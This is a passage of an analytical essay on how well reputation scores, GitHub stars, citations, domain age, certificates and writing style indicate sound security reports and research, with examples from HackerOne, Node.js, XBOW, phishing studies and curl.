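Researchers on HackerOne start with 100 reputation points and gain or lose points when programmes reach verdicts on their reports. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists the current values. A second score, Signal, is the average number of points per report. It ranges from −10 to 7 and excludes several kinds of report, which *Signal & Impact* lists.

| Verdict on the report | Reputation | Counts towards Signal |
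|---|---|---|
| Triaged (accepted for action) or resolved | +7 | Yes |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent before that report was public | +2 | No |
| Informative (useful, but needs no security action) | 0 | No |
| Withdrawn by its author | 0 | No |
| Not applicable | −5 | Yes |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent after that report was public | −5 | No |
| Spam | −10 | Yes |

Bounties add another 10 to 50 points to reputation, but nothing to Signal. HackerOne admits in *Expanding Reputation* that it introduced Signal because the reputation total sometimes obscured quality behind quantity. The points from five resolved reports offset the points lost on seven that are not applicable, so a researcher who submits many reports can keep a respectable total while being wrong more often than right.

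Programmes can require a minimum Signal, calculated over the previous 365 days. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, researchers who fall short get three trial reports to use across all the programmes whose requirements they miss. One accepted report restores all three. Researchers who use them up without success have to wait 90 days. GitHub adopted a Signal requirement in July 2026 to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. It gives the number of trial reports as four (GitHub, 2026), so HackerOne may have changed the allowance recently.

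### What a threshold of 1.0 lets through

HackerOne's default threshold is 0.0. It used to call 1.0 "Strict", and it describes that setting as limiting submissions to researchers with a demonstrable record of success. The points show how much success that takes. For a researcher with r resolved reports and n that were not applicable,

Signal = (7r − 5n) ÷ (r + n).

This is at least 1 when 7r − 5n ≥ r + n, which simplifies to r ≥ n, so the researcher can send one inapplicable report for every resolved one. Spam lowers the score more, and it takes 11 resolved reports to offset 6 marked as spam. In general, a threshold of T allows up to (7 − T) ÷ (5 + T) inapplicable reports for each resolved one.

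| Threshold | Smallest share resolved | Inapplicable reports tolerated per 10 resolved |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | 20 |
| 0.0 | 42% | 14 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 10 |
| 3.0 | 67% | 5 |
| 7.0 | 100% | 0 |

A 50% validity rate may still be better than average. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites a company figure that roughly a quarter of the 46,947 reports submitted in March 2026 were valid and exploitable.

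Luck also has a large effect on a short record. HackerOne calculates Signal once a researcher has more than three closed reports. Suppose each of a researcher's reports has a 25% chance of being resolved and is otherwise closed as not applicable. This researcher has a 26% chance of meeting the threshold after four reports, but only a 1.4% chance after twenty. A much better researcher, whose reports each have a 60% chance of being resolved, would have an 18% chance of missing the threshold after four.

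The treatment of informative reports matters more. In the 2016 version of the rules, Signal left out only withdrawn and duplicate reports, so each informative one pulled the average towards zero. Ten resolved and sixty informative reports would have given a Signal of 1.0. Under the current rules they give 7.0, the highest possible score. In *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, which announced changes to the formula, johnk wrote that HackerOne wanted researchers to have peace of mind about reports that turn out to be informative.

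A report closed as informative does not lower the reporter's Signal. This leniency was reasonable when people wrote their reports by hand. But many AI-assisted reports now describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities, like 36 of the 45 that curl received from OSS Scanner. If a programme closes these as informative, a reporter can send any number of them without lowering their Signal.

### The Node.js threshold

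Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, began requiring a Signal of 1.0 in January 2026. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) attributes the change to the more than 30 reports its security team received between 15 December and 15 January. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at 6 or 7 a month. In its first-quarter update, the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts the project, counted over 30 invalid reports in the same period, which would mean nearly all the reports were invalid.

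At first, newcomers without a score could still report through HackerOne. On 19 February the project closed that route too, and asked them to contact its security staff on Slack. Someone whose first discovery is a serious flaw in Node.js therefore can't report it through the normal channel, however good the report is. The threshold was still in force in mid-2026, when Node.js' *Security Reporting* page directed everyone below 1.0 to Slack.

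The OpenJS Foundation (2026) wrote in its second-quarter update that reports to Node.js rose 4.6-fold in February and reached 65 in March, about twice the number that had prompted the threshold. If Node.js enforced its rules as announced, everyone who sent one of those 65 reports already had a Signal of at least 1.0.

The threshold may still have helped, because reports surged across the whole platform at the same time. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of AI-driven volume on HackerOne to February and puts the increase at over 100%. Without the threshold, Node.js might have received far more than 65 reports. But the project also stopped paying bounties that quarter, which should have discouraged some people from reporting.

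A proper test would compare the share of sound reports before and after the change, or above and below the threshold. The published figures allow neither comparison. Lee writes that HackerOne's signal-to-noise ratio is improving, but gives no number. The company also introduced identity checks and automatic closures within months of promoting the thresholds.

The project's contributors don't seem to have considered the problem solved. HeroDevs' *Node.js Collaboration Summit London 2026* (2026) reports that they were discussing higher Signal requirements at a meeting in April. In August, a maintainer wrote in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) about receiving 20 to 40 reports a week to triage. Almost all were written by AI, though some may have concerned other projects. By October, the OpenJS Foundation had funding to test whether Node.js could fix some flaws in public,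 as it announced in *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*. If several AI tools can find the same flaw on demand, keeping it secret may protect nobody, and a public list would show reporters when someone else had already reported it.

### Do reviewers favour a high score?

A score that summarises reviewers' verdicts is less useful if it also influences those verdicts. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for this influence in 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports. It searched within each category of weakness for pairs of reports with very similar text but different verdicts, and found 259 pairs.

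In 155 of the pairs (59.85%), the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict. The reverse happened in 66 (25.48%), and in the other 38 the two reporters had equal reputations. Leaving out the ties, the reporter with the higher reputation did better 70% of the time. That split is too uneven to be chance, unless a few reports appear in many of the pairs.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to be more lenient towards people with high reputations. Another possible explanation is that a good record gives reviewers information that the text does not. Experienced researchers may choose targets where a flaw matters, or attach a video that proves the attack works.

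The study's own example fits the rival explanation at least as well, because similar reports about different targets can deserve different verdicts. Two people reported clickjacking, a trick in which an attacker hides one web page beneath another so that visitors click on something they can't see. Their proofs of concept were nearly identical. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw for a reporter with 8,342 points, while Kubernetes, a project for managing software on many servers, marked the report from someone with 44 points "Informative". However, the first report concerned a web application, where a stray click might change something important. The second concerned kubernetes.io, and the reviewers said they chose "Informative" because no sensitive change was involved.

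The reputation figures have problems too. Zheng and colleagues took them from reporters' public profiles, which presumably show scores from when the data were collected, not when the reports were submitted. If so, an accepted report would already have raised its reporter's score, and a rejected one might have lowered it. The study also set missing scores to 0, which could exaggerate the link between reputation and acceptance if scores were missing more often for people whose reports were rejected.

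In a second analysis, the team used a language model they had trained to predict verdicts from the text alone. They split the reports at the median reputation and compared the model's predictions with the reviewers' decisions.

| | Higher-reputation half | Lower-reputation half |
|---|---|---|
| Of reports the model rejected, share that reviewers accepted | 59.26% | 31.21% |
| Of reports the model accepted, share that reviewers rejected | 5.31% | 13.01% |
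| Of reports reviewers rejected, share that the model accepted | 69.4% | 53.4% |
| Of reports reviewers accepted, share that the model rejected | 3.5% | 5.6% |

Together, these numbers imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all reports from the higher half and 79% from the lower half. That difference is enough to produce the gap in the first row, which looks like favouritism. If the model had made errors at the same average rates in both halves, the first row would be 60% and 31%, and the second 5% and 15%. So these rows mostly reflect that reviewers accept more reports from people with high reputations, and they would look much the same whether reviewers were lenient towards those people or those people wrote better reports.

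Zheng and colleagues also treat the third row as a sign of leniency, but that row describes the model's mistakes, judged against the reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers were lenient and rejected only the most obvious failures from reputable people, the model should have accepted fewer of those rejected reports, but it accepted more. This is weak evidence against leniency, since experienced researchers may write more convincing reports.

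Reviewers are still likely to be somewhat lenient toward work with high scores. In the experiment with Vernon Smith's finance paper, changing only the author's name on the manuscript changed many reviewers' verdicts. A similar experiment could test for this leniency by hiding the scores from a random half of reviewers.

The study also gives a rough estimate of how well reputation separates sound reports from unsound ones. If the two halves are equal in size, treating a below-median reputation as a warning sign would flag about 74% of rejected reports and 46% of accepted ones. The resulting likelihood ratio of 1.6 is probably an overestimate, because the verdicts affected the reputation scores.

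The sample is also very different from a live queue. Programmes had accepted 86% of these reports, whereas the OpenJS Foundation's projects Express and Lodash reject 70 to 90% of what they receive. In a queue where a quarter of reports are sound, 41% of the reports without the same flag would be sound, compared with 17% of those with it. A reviewer could use the flag to decide which reports to open first, but discarding all the flagged reports would lose almost half the sound ones.

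### Buying stars

HackerOne's scores at least come from people who looked at the reports, whereas anyone with a GitHub account can star a project without running it. Many developers still use star counts to choose software, and a reader of a safety paper may glance at them when deciding whether to trust the code.

Merchants sell GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. People also use exchanges to star one another's projects, and some companies have offered gifts for stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes StarScout, a tool built to find stars obtained in these ways.

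StarScout looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The second is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at around the same time. For example, three accounts and three projects could form such a group if each project received stars from at least two of the accounts within 30 days. A merchant who promises to deliver stars quickly has trouble avoiding both patterns, because the accounts must be either disposable or reused. An honest newcomer can match the first pattern by accident, so StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected stars. It then separates the merchants' customers from popular projects that the fake accounts star as camouflage.

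In data from July 2019 to December 2024, He and colleagues found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns. The suspected fakes make up about 2% of the 326 million stars in the archive the researchers used.

To check the method, they applied it to a malware campaign that others had already confirmed, and it caught 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. That measures its sensitivity for only one campaign. The evidence on false alarms is less direct. Up to 90% of the projects and accounts that the tool flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, 16 times the rate for random ones. Most of the flagged ones were probably fraudulent, but people also delete honest projects, and GitHub may have removed some accounts because it noticed the same patterns.

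Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware. One project posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. It had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. Among the projects that weren't malware, AI and language-model tools were one of the main groups for which fake stars were bought.

He et al. found that fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability, so buying them seems to be a poor investment for legitimate companies. But two months is long enough for a malware author whose project will soon be gone anyway.

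Even genuine stars measure attention more than quality. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that star counts correlated only moderately with use and did not predict whether a project would last. A few hundred stars on a new project are therefore almost no evidence that its code works. A large count built up over several years is harder to fake, but it mainly shows that many people have heard of the project.

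### Buying citations

*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) documents a market for citations, even though they should be harder to buy because somebody has to write and publish a document that contains them. It describes "citation mills", the counterpart of paper mills, and traces purchased citations to a journal that supplied them. Google Scholar, which many people use to look up citation counts, makes this easier because it indexes almost any document it finds online. The researchers demonstrated this weakness with a profile for a fictional scientist.

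Older kinds of citation manipulation leave traces in the network of who cites whom. Self-citation puts the same author at both ends of a link, and members of a citation cartel cite one another unusually often. A purchased citation, however, can come from a paper by a stranger with no other connection to the buyer. Because the payment happens outside the network, nobody can tell from the links alone that a particular citation was bought. Any count based on those links will miss some purchases, so the true size of the market is uncertain.

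An editor can still examine where an author's citations come from. Forty citations from one obscure journal deserve more suspicion than forty from unconnected research groups. This check takes longer than reading the total, however, and citation counts are attractive for triage because they are quick to read.

It is also unclear how well citation counts predict replication, even when nobody has inflated them. Wu and colleagues' replication estimates correlated with the overall records of a paper's authors rather than with the paper's own citations, and a citation mill can inflate those records too.

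### Climbing a leaderboard with real findings

A bounty hunter can also raise a score without fraud by automating the work that earns it. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, entered its AI system on HackerOne like any other researcher. The system reached first place on the US leaderboard, and it then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

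XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company's AI system became a top bug hunter on HackerOne. XBOW had language models read the bug bounty programmes' rules, ranked potential targets by how promising they looked, and grouped near-identical websites to avoid wasting effort. Separate checks then tested each finding. For a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, for example, an automated browser opened the site to see whether the code ran. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who worked on the system, credits its success to such checks and warns against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability. XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

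The company writes that programme owners confirmed every submission, but its own breakdown of nearly 1,060 reports contradicts this.

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Programmes had accepted 433 of the 886 reports with a verdict, or 49%. The current Signal formula would leave out the duplicate and informative reports. Even if it counted all 36 inapplicable reports, and treated triaged reports as successes, the account would have a Signal of 6.1 out of 7. XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of those 36, which would push the score closer to 7. A maintainer who saw that score could easily assume that almost every report from this account leads to a fix, when programmes accepted only about half.

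Detecting false findings would not remove XBOW from the leaderboard, because hundreds of its findings were real. Its high rank is fair evidence that it can find certain flaws in websites, but weaker evidence of how well it would do on a program like curl. Rank also depends on volume, so a person who sends ten excellent reports a year will rank below a system that sends a thousand, even if only half of those are good.

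HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before they submit to bug bounties. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* lists tying reputations to verified people as one of the aims. This should make it harder to abandon a bad score and start again. It does not stop someone with a good score from switching to an unreliable tool, and the 365-day average would reflect the change slowly. An account with XBOW's record could send nearly 400 inapplicable reports before its Signal fell below 1.0.

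## Domain age, certificates and hosting

Some claims appear on web pages outside any platform that scores their authors, but a reader can look up the history of a page's address in seconds. People who filter phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away passwords or money, have used this history for years, so there is plenty of data on how well it works for them. It is much less clear whether this history helps in judging research findings or security reports.

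### Reading a domain's age

A domain is the part of a web address that somebody registers, such as example.com, and its age is the time since its registration. Buyers register a domain through a company called a registrar, and the registry that runs the ending (here .com) records the date. Anyone can look up that date through WHOIS or its successor, RDAP.

A domain's registration date is sometimes missing. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Sommese and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains and could get dates from WHOIS and RDAP for only 62.4% of them. They raised this to 76.3% by using other traces, such as archived lists of active domains and public certificate logs. These traces show when somebody first recorded the domain, so the domain may be older than they suggest.

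The registration date can also mislead. A domain keeps its old date if a stranger buys it before it lapses, but gets a new one if the owner lets it lapse completely and a stranger then registers it.

Filters use domain age because criminals replace their domains quickly. Once a security company blocklists a phishing domain, browsers and email providers stop people from reaching it, and the criminal moves to a new one, which may cost a dollar. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, found that for some domain endings popular with criminals, owners renewed as few as 0.5% of their domains.

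### How old attack domains are

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1,520,050 domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that runs many security scanners at once. At least five scanners had flagged each domain as malicious. Mashood and Nabeel judged that attackers had created 89.3% of the domains and that the rest were legitimate sites that attackers had hacked.

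The median age at first detection was 60 days for the 1,158,280 attackers' domains where it could be calculated. VirusTotal had detected 7.4% within a day of registration, 29.9% within a week and 90% within 403 days. A filter that blocked every domain less than a week old would therefore miss about 70% of attack domains. A filter that checks messages as they arrive might do somewhat better, because an attacker may use a domain for days before any scanner detects it.

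These figures are partly circular. Mashood and Nabeel classed a domain as compromised if it was among the 500,000 most popular, or if it was at least three years old when it first appeared on VirusTotal. Of the 162,129 domains classed as compromised, 157,707 were included because of age alone. A domain that a criminal had already owned for four years was therefore left out of the age figures, so attack domains look younger than they are.

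If attackers had created all 159,291 domains that met the age test, the share first seen within a week would fall only from 29.9% to 26.3%, but the 90th percentile would rise from 403 days to more than three years. Although the data are good evidence that many attack domains are young, they give little support to the claim that few are old.

Other studies have the same problem. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined what attracts phishers to particular registrars, and included only domains that were at most 90 days old when they reached a blocklist. That is a sensible way to exclude hacked sites, but it means the sample can't show how often phishers use older domains.

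### How many new domains are harmful

Mashood and Nabeel had no harmless domains for comparison, so their study gives a sensitivity but no false-alarm rate. Rose and Aaron supply some of the missing data for generic domains, whose endings, such as .com and .shop, do not belong to a country. Customers registered 84,961,989 of these in 2025, and by 18 May 2026 security companies had blocklisted 8,496,811 of them, or 10%.

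The true share is probably higher, because blocklists miss some domains and will add others later. Rose and Aaron expect the blocklisted total to reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026. A study by ICANN, which oversees generic domains, found about two unlisted domains in the same registration batches for every three listed ones, so they add two-thirds to their total. This gives 16.8 million, or 20% of new domains, which would still leave four out of five harmless.

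CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* objects that the 10% includes blocklist entries that the lists' providers do not attribute to any specific kind of harm. The definition of abuse greatly affects the count. Rose and Aaron's eight sources listed 14.9 million domains in 2025, whereas the four used by the NetBeacon Institute, which also measures domain abuse, listed 375,311. Even if all 375,311 were new generic domains, they would be only 0.4% of the year's registrations. Rose and Aaron reply that many unlabelled entries are scams, such as fake shops, for which the blocklists have no standard category.

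Their totals also allow a rough estimate of how often an age rule would flag harmless domains. At the end of 2025 there were just under 252 million generic domains, 8.5 million of them blocklisted. Of the remaining 243.5 million or so, 76.5 million were less than a year old. If people registered those evenly through the year, about 0.6% of harmless domains were under a week old on any given day.

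| Rule: flag domains younger than | Attack domains flagged | Harmless domains flagged (estimate) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% | 0.09% | about 85 |
| 7 days | 29.9% | 0.6% | about 50 |
| 60 days | 50% | 5% | about 10 |
| 403 days | 90% | at least 31% | under 3 |

These ratios are strong for provenance signals, but the rules with the highest ratios catch few attacks. The estimate also assumes that a harmless link is equally likely to lead to any harmless domain. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary email, where most links lead to old, popular sites, and would be far higher among links to newly launched projects.

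A new domain's ending adds considerable evidence about whether it is malicious. Criminals had registered and used at least 4.9% of the new .com domains in 2025, 34.6% of the new .top domains and 72.9% of the new .locker domains. Learning that a new domain ends in .top multiplies the odds that it is malicious by about five. Price is probably part of the reason, since Nosyk and colleagues found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains.

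### Hacked sites and patient criminals

Lim and colleagues avoided much of the circularity by sorting phishing domains mainly by name. They counted a domain as maliciously registered if its name contained or imitated a brand, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names registered together. These criteria covered 66.1% of the domains, and they treated the rest as compromised. The median domain age at first blocklist detection was 16.3 days for the maliciously registered group and 86 days for the compromised group.

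A legitimate website that has been hacked should usually be older than 86 days. Rose and Aaron consider domains that reach a blocklist within 90 days of registration too new to have been hacked. By that rule, more than half of Lim and colleagues' compromised domains with known dates would be malicious. Many of them probably belonged to phishers who had chosen inconspicuous names. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) classify about three quarters of phishing domains in recent years as malicious, and they also treat the rest as compromised.

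An age filter will pass a hacked site that has been online for ten years, as well as many domains that phishers register themselves. In Lim and colleagues' data, the median age at detection was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service but 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. A rule that flags domains less than a week old would have caught more than half of the Postal Service imitations and far fewer of the Microsoft ones. The data do not show whether the phishers imitating Microsoft waited before using their domains or the blocklists were slow to find them.

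Rose and Aaron report that some criminals leave domains unused for months because filters distrust new ones. Between June and December 2025, blocklists added 2.32 million domains that dated from 2024, so these were at least about five months old when they were listed. In Spence's terms, age is a signal that dishonest owners can acquire as easily as honest ones. A phisher can buy a hundred domains for $1 each and simply wait three months for them to age. Age remains useful against phishing mainly because many phishers use their domains soon after registering them.

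### The rise and fall of the padlock

For more than twenty years, browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the site and its visitor. HTTPS requires a certificate, a file in which an outside organisation vouches that whoever runs the site controls its domain. For the cheapest kind of certificate, the organisation doesn't check who that person is or whether they are honest. But many people took the padlock to mean that a site was safe, and advice on online shopping encouraged them to look for it.

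Phishers responded by getting certificates. TechBeacon's *How do you protect your users against phishing?* quotes the security journalist Brian Krebs, who reported that 49% of phishing sites had the padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* says that by 2023 Google was warning that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS.

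The share of phishing sites that a missing padlock would flag fell from 75% to 51% in a year, and then almost to zero. But a missing padlock was never a good flag for websites in general. Bitdefender cites Google's figure that only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in about 2013, so a missing padlock would have flagged the other 86%. By 2023, over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. The padlock could only have been informative on a narrower set of sites, such as banks and shops, where honest owners had adopted it and phishers hadn't, until free certificates removed that difference.

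Google announced in the Chromium Blog post *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral symbol for settings. HTTPS encryption still stops others on the network from reading or altering what a visitor sends, whether the site belongs to a bank or a phisher.

### What certificates and hosting still show

A certificate shows who issued it and how long it lasts. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) compared 762 phishing domains under Denmark's .dk ending, 1,260 popular Danish domains and 2,000 little-visited ones. They found certificates for only 270 of the phishing domains, perhaps because the database they searched was incomplete.

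| | Phishing | Little-visited | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate lasts about three months | 94% | 95% | 76% |
| Owner registered outside Denmark | 18% | 10% | 8% |

A three-month certificate has a likelihood ratio of 1.24 against popular sites and 0.99 against little-visited ones. The results for issuers are similar. Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services, which both offer free certificates, had issued 87.4% of the phishing sites' certificates, but Let's Encrypt alone had issued 87.6% of those for little-visited sites. The country of registration is slightly more informative, with a ratio of 1.8 against little-visited sites, but it would still flag one in ten honest small sites.

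How good the signal looks depends largely on the choice of controls, as it does with Sabel and colleagues' rule for fake papers. Little-visited sites are the more realistic comparison, because people can recognise Denmark's largest newspaper without a filter.

Hacked sites may explain some of the resemblance. Pelekoudas and colleagues sorted the phishing domains by the kind of organisation each name suggested, and treated the result as a list of the sectors that phishers impersonate. The list includes 140 local businesses and 63 personal websites. A phisher has little to gain from impersonating a personal website, but may well break into one and put a fake bank page there. Such a site would resemble other small Danish sites in its certificate and ownership.

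Hosting, meaning whose computers deliver a site's pages, is no better a signal. Mashood and Nabeel found 43% of their attack domains on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors to speed up and protect the sites. Many honest sites use Cloudflare too, which is part of its appeal to attackers, since a filter can't block everything on Cloudflare without blocking those sites as well. Lim and colleagues found 96.6% of the phishing domains in their hosting analysis on Amazon's servers. Results this far apart suggest that the figures depend heavily on which domains a study samples. Pelekoudas and colleagues saw no clear difference in hosting between phishing and honest sites.

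### From malicious sites to false claims

Phishing domains are young because blocklists make old ones useless. Browsers don't block websites for publishing false research findings, so the owners have no need to replace them, and an unsound claim can stay at the same address for decades. People who have made a real discovery also often register a new domain to announce it. Domain age is therefore a weaker signal of unsound research than of phishing.

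The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company that found the flaw independently of a researcher at Google, registered heartbleed.com on 5 April 2014 and published an explanation there two days later. A one-week rule would have flagged the page on the day many administrators needed to read it. They had better evidence than the domain's age, since OpenSSL's own developers had released a fix.

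A harder case came in March 2018, when CTS Labs, a little-known security firm, announced flaws in AMD processors. It published them on amdflaws.com, with video interviews and graphics for the press. According to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018), the domain was registered at least three weeks earlier, yet the firm gave AMD only 24 hours' notice, when the industry standard is at least 90 days. PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question* noted that the firm's main website was also new, dating from June 2017.

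The firm's motives also looked bad. CyberScoop quotes the firm's disclaimer that it might have "an economic interest in the performance of the securities" of the companies it wrote about. Viceroy Research, which profits when the share prices of its targets fall, argued that the flaws made AMD's shares worth $0.00 and that AMD would have to file for bankruptcy.

The flaws were real. According to readers in the AnandTech Forums thread *amdflaws.com*, AMD accepted them, pointed out that attackers would need administrator rights to use them, and promised fixes soon. An attacker with those rights already controls most of what happens on a computer, so the flaws were much less alarming than the website suggested.

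Anyone who dismissed the whole report because of its provenance would have been right to reject Viceroy's valuation, but would also have rejected flaws that were real. The financial interest was a good reason to doubt the claims about severity, because severity is easier to exaggerate than the existence of a flaw, which AMD's engineers could test for themselves. The new domain added little because it showed only that somebody had prepared a publicity campaign, which was already obvious from the videos.

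These two cases do not give a false-alarm rate, and people remember them partly because the flaws were real. Measuring the rate would require a list of security announcements on new domains, including those whose reported flaws turned out not to be real.

### Old domains that anyone can use

Most research and security claims do not have a domain of their own. Papers appear on preprint servers, code appears on GitHub, and curl receives its vulnerability reports through HackerOne. Each of these platforms has had the same domain for many years, and domain age has a likelihood ratio of 1 there because it is the same for every upload.

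Phishers also exploit this by using services that let anyone create a free site under an established domain. Lim and colleagues give the example of a fake postal page at an address ending in blogspot.com, which belongs to a legitimate blogging service. They removed such services from their data, as did Nosyk and colleagues, because the domain's owner is innocent. This makes sense for a study of registrations, but it excludes the attacks that an age filter is certain to miss. The excluded cases are also the ones most like a paper on a preprint server, which matters to anyone applying the results to research claims.

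A domain's age can be more useful when it contradicts something else on the site. A hijacked journal is a fake website that copies the title and registration number of a real journal and charges researchers to publish there, usually without any review. If a journal's site has issues going back to 1985 but its domain was registered last spring, a reader has reason to check whether the society or university that runs the journal links to the site. The mismatch may be innocent, since real journals change publishers and addresses.

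Some hijackers avoid this contradiction by acquiring the journal's original domain after its publisher forgets to renew it. If they get it before the registration lapses completely, the domain keeps its original registration date and its links from libraries and other journals. The domain's age then makes the fake site look more trustworthy. In either case, identifying a hijacked journal shows that a paper probably received no proper review, but not that the paper is wrong, because honest researchers also fall for these sites.

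### The domain in the MIT case

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on arXiv, a long-established preprint server. He reported that 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company discovered more new materials after receiving an AI tool. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research.

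This case involved a suspicious domain, corningresearch.com, but the paper did not appear there. On 31 January 2025 the glassmaker Corning complained about the domain to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that handles domain disputes. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that, according to WIPO's written decision, Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He did not respond to the complaint, and Corning won the domain.

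Dugan and Lahart point out that whoever controlled such a domain could have created email addresses that seemed to belong to the company, but they do not report that anyone did. Toner-Rodgers told other students that his data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M, the two companies that seemed to fit his description, denied running the experiment or sharing data with him.

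A domain-age filter would not have helped the paper's readers, who found it on a server that had hosted research since the 1990s. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, raised the doubts. He thought the technology was too good for its supposed date and wrote to two of the student's professors on 5 January, more than three weeks before Corning's complaint. The domain would have mattered only to someone who received a message from it. Whatever the domain's age, that person could usefully have asked Corning, through an address on its main website, whether corningresearch.com belonged to the company.

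## Writing style and the detection of AI-written text

Papers on a preprint server share a domain, so readers who want a quick impression of one usually look at the prose. Polished prose used to be a reasonable, if weak, sign of careful work, because writing fluently took effort and people who have worked on a problem for years tend to describe it well.

### Polish and publication

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this still holds. They collected about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences and law), and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

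To detect AI use, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023, when few authors could have used ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They measured the typical word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites, then classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was close enough to that of the rewrites.

They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

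reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Complexity is the Flesch Reading Ease score with its sign reversed. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word has a complexity of −29. Using longer words to bring the average to 2.0 syllables raises it to −12, and a language model can do that in seconds without changing the findings. The score doesn't measure clarity, so a muddled abstract full of long words also counts as complex.

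The team checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, a pattern that held for all three preprint servers, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The reversal also appeared when the team instead counted syllables per word, participial clauses or promotional language, and it remained after they controlled for field and month of posting.

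They repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They used the reviewers' scores as the outcome and again saw the reversal. This matters because the scores also cover rejected papers and do not depend on a journal's speed.

Neither outcome is the same as soundness. Publication means an editor and some reviewers found a paper convincing and interesting enough to publish, usually without repeating any of the work. A sound but dull paper may never get published. A preprint from May 2024 also had less than two months to appear in a journal before the data ended.

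Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work. That may be right, but at least two other explanations fit. Reviewers may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked papers down for it, in which case the style itself affected the measure of quality. Or the negative slope might reflect how much authors relied on the model. The AI-assisted group includes both researchers who only had their grammar corrected and researchers who had the model write everything, and abstracts written entirely by the model would probably be more complex.

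The result is hard to use in triage even if the first explanation is correct. Polished prose counts for a paper in one group and against it in the other, so an editor has to know which group a paper belongs to before using its prose as evidence. The published result also covers only the direction of the slope within each group. This does not determine the likelihood ratio of an "AI-assisted" flag, because AI-assisted papers could fare better or worse overall and still show the same slope.

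Editors will have more papers to sort as well. After authors began using AI, they posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to fall back on pedigree and affiliation, which also have weaknesses.

### The curl reports, 2019 to 2026

Vulnerability reports allow a more direct test than preprints because the maintainers have to find out whether each reported flaw exists. Curl's record is especially useful because it covers the years before language models, a flood of bad AI-written reports, and a period in which nearly every report involved AI.

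Curl started paying for reports in 2019, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, from spring 2025, Stenberg (bagder) counted 520 reports. The project had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities, found that another 104 described ordinary bugs, and marked only 11 as AI slop.

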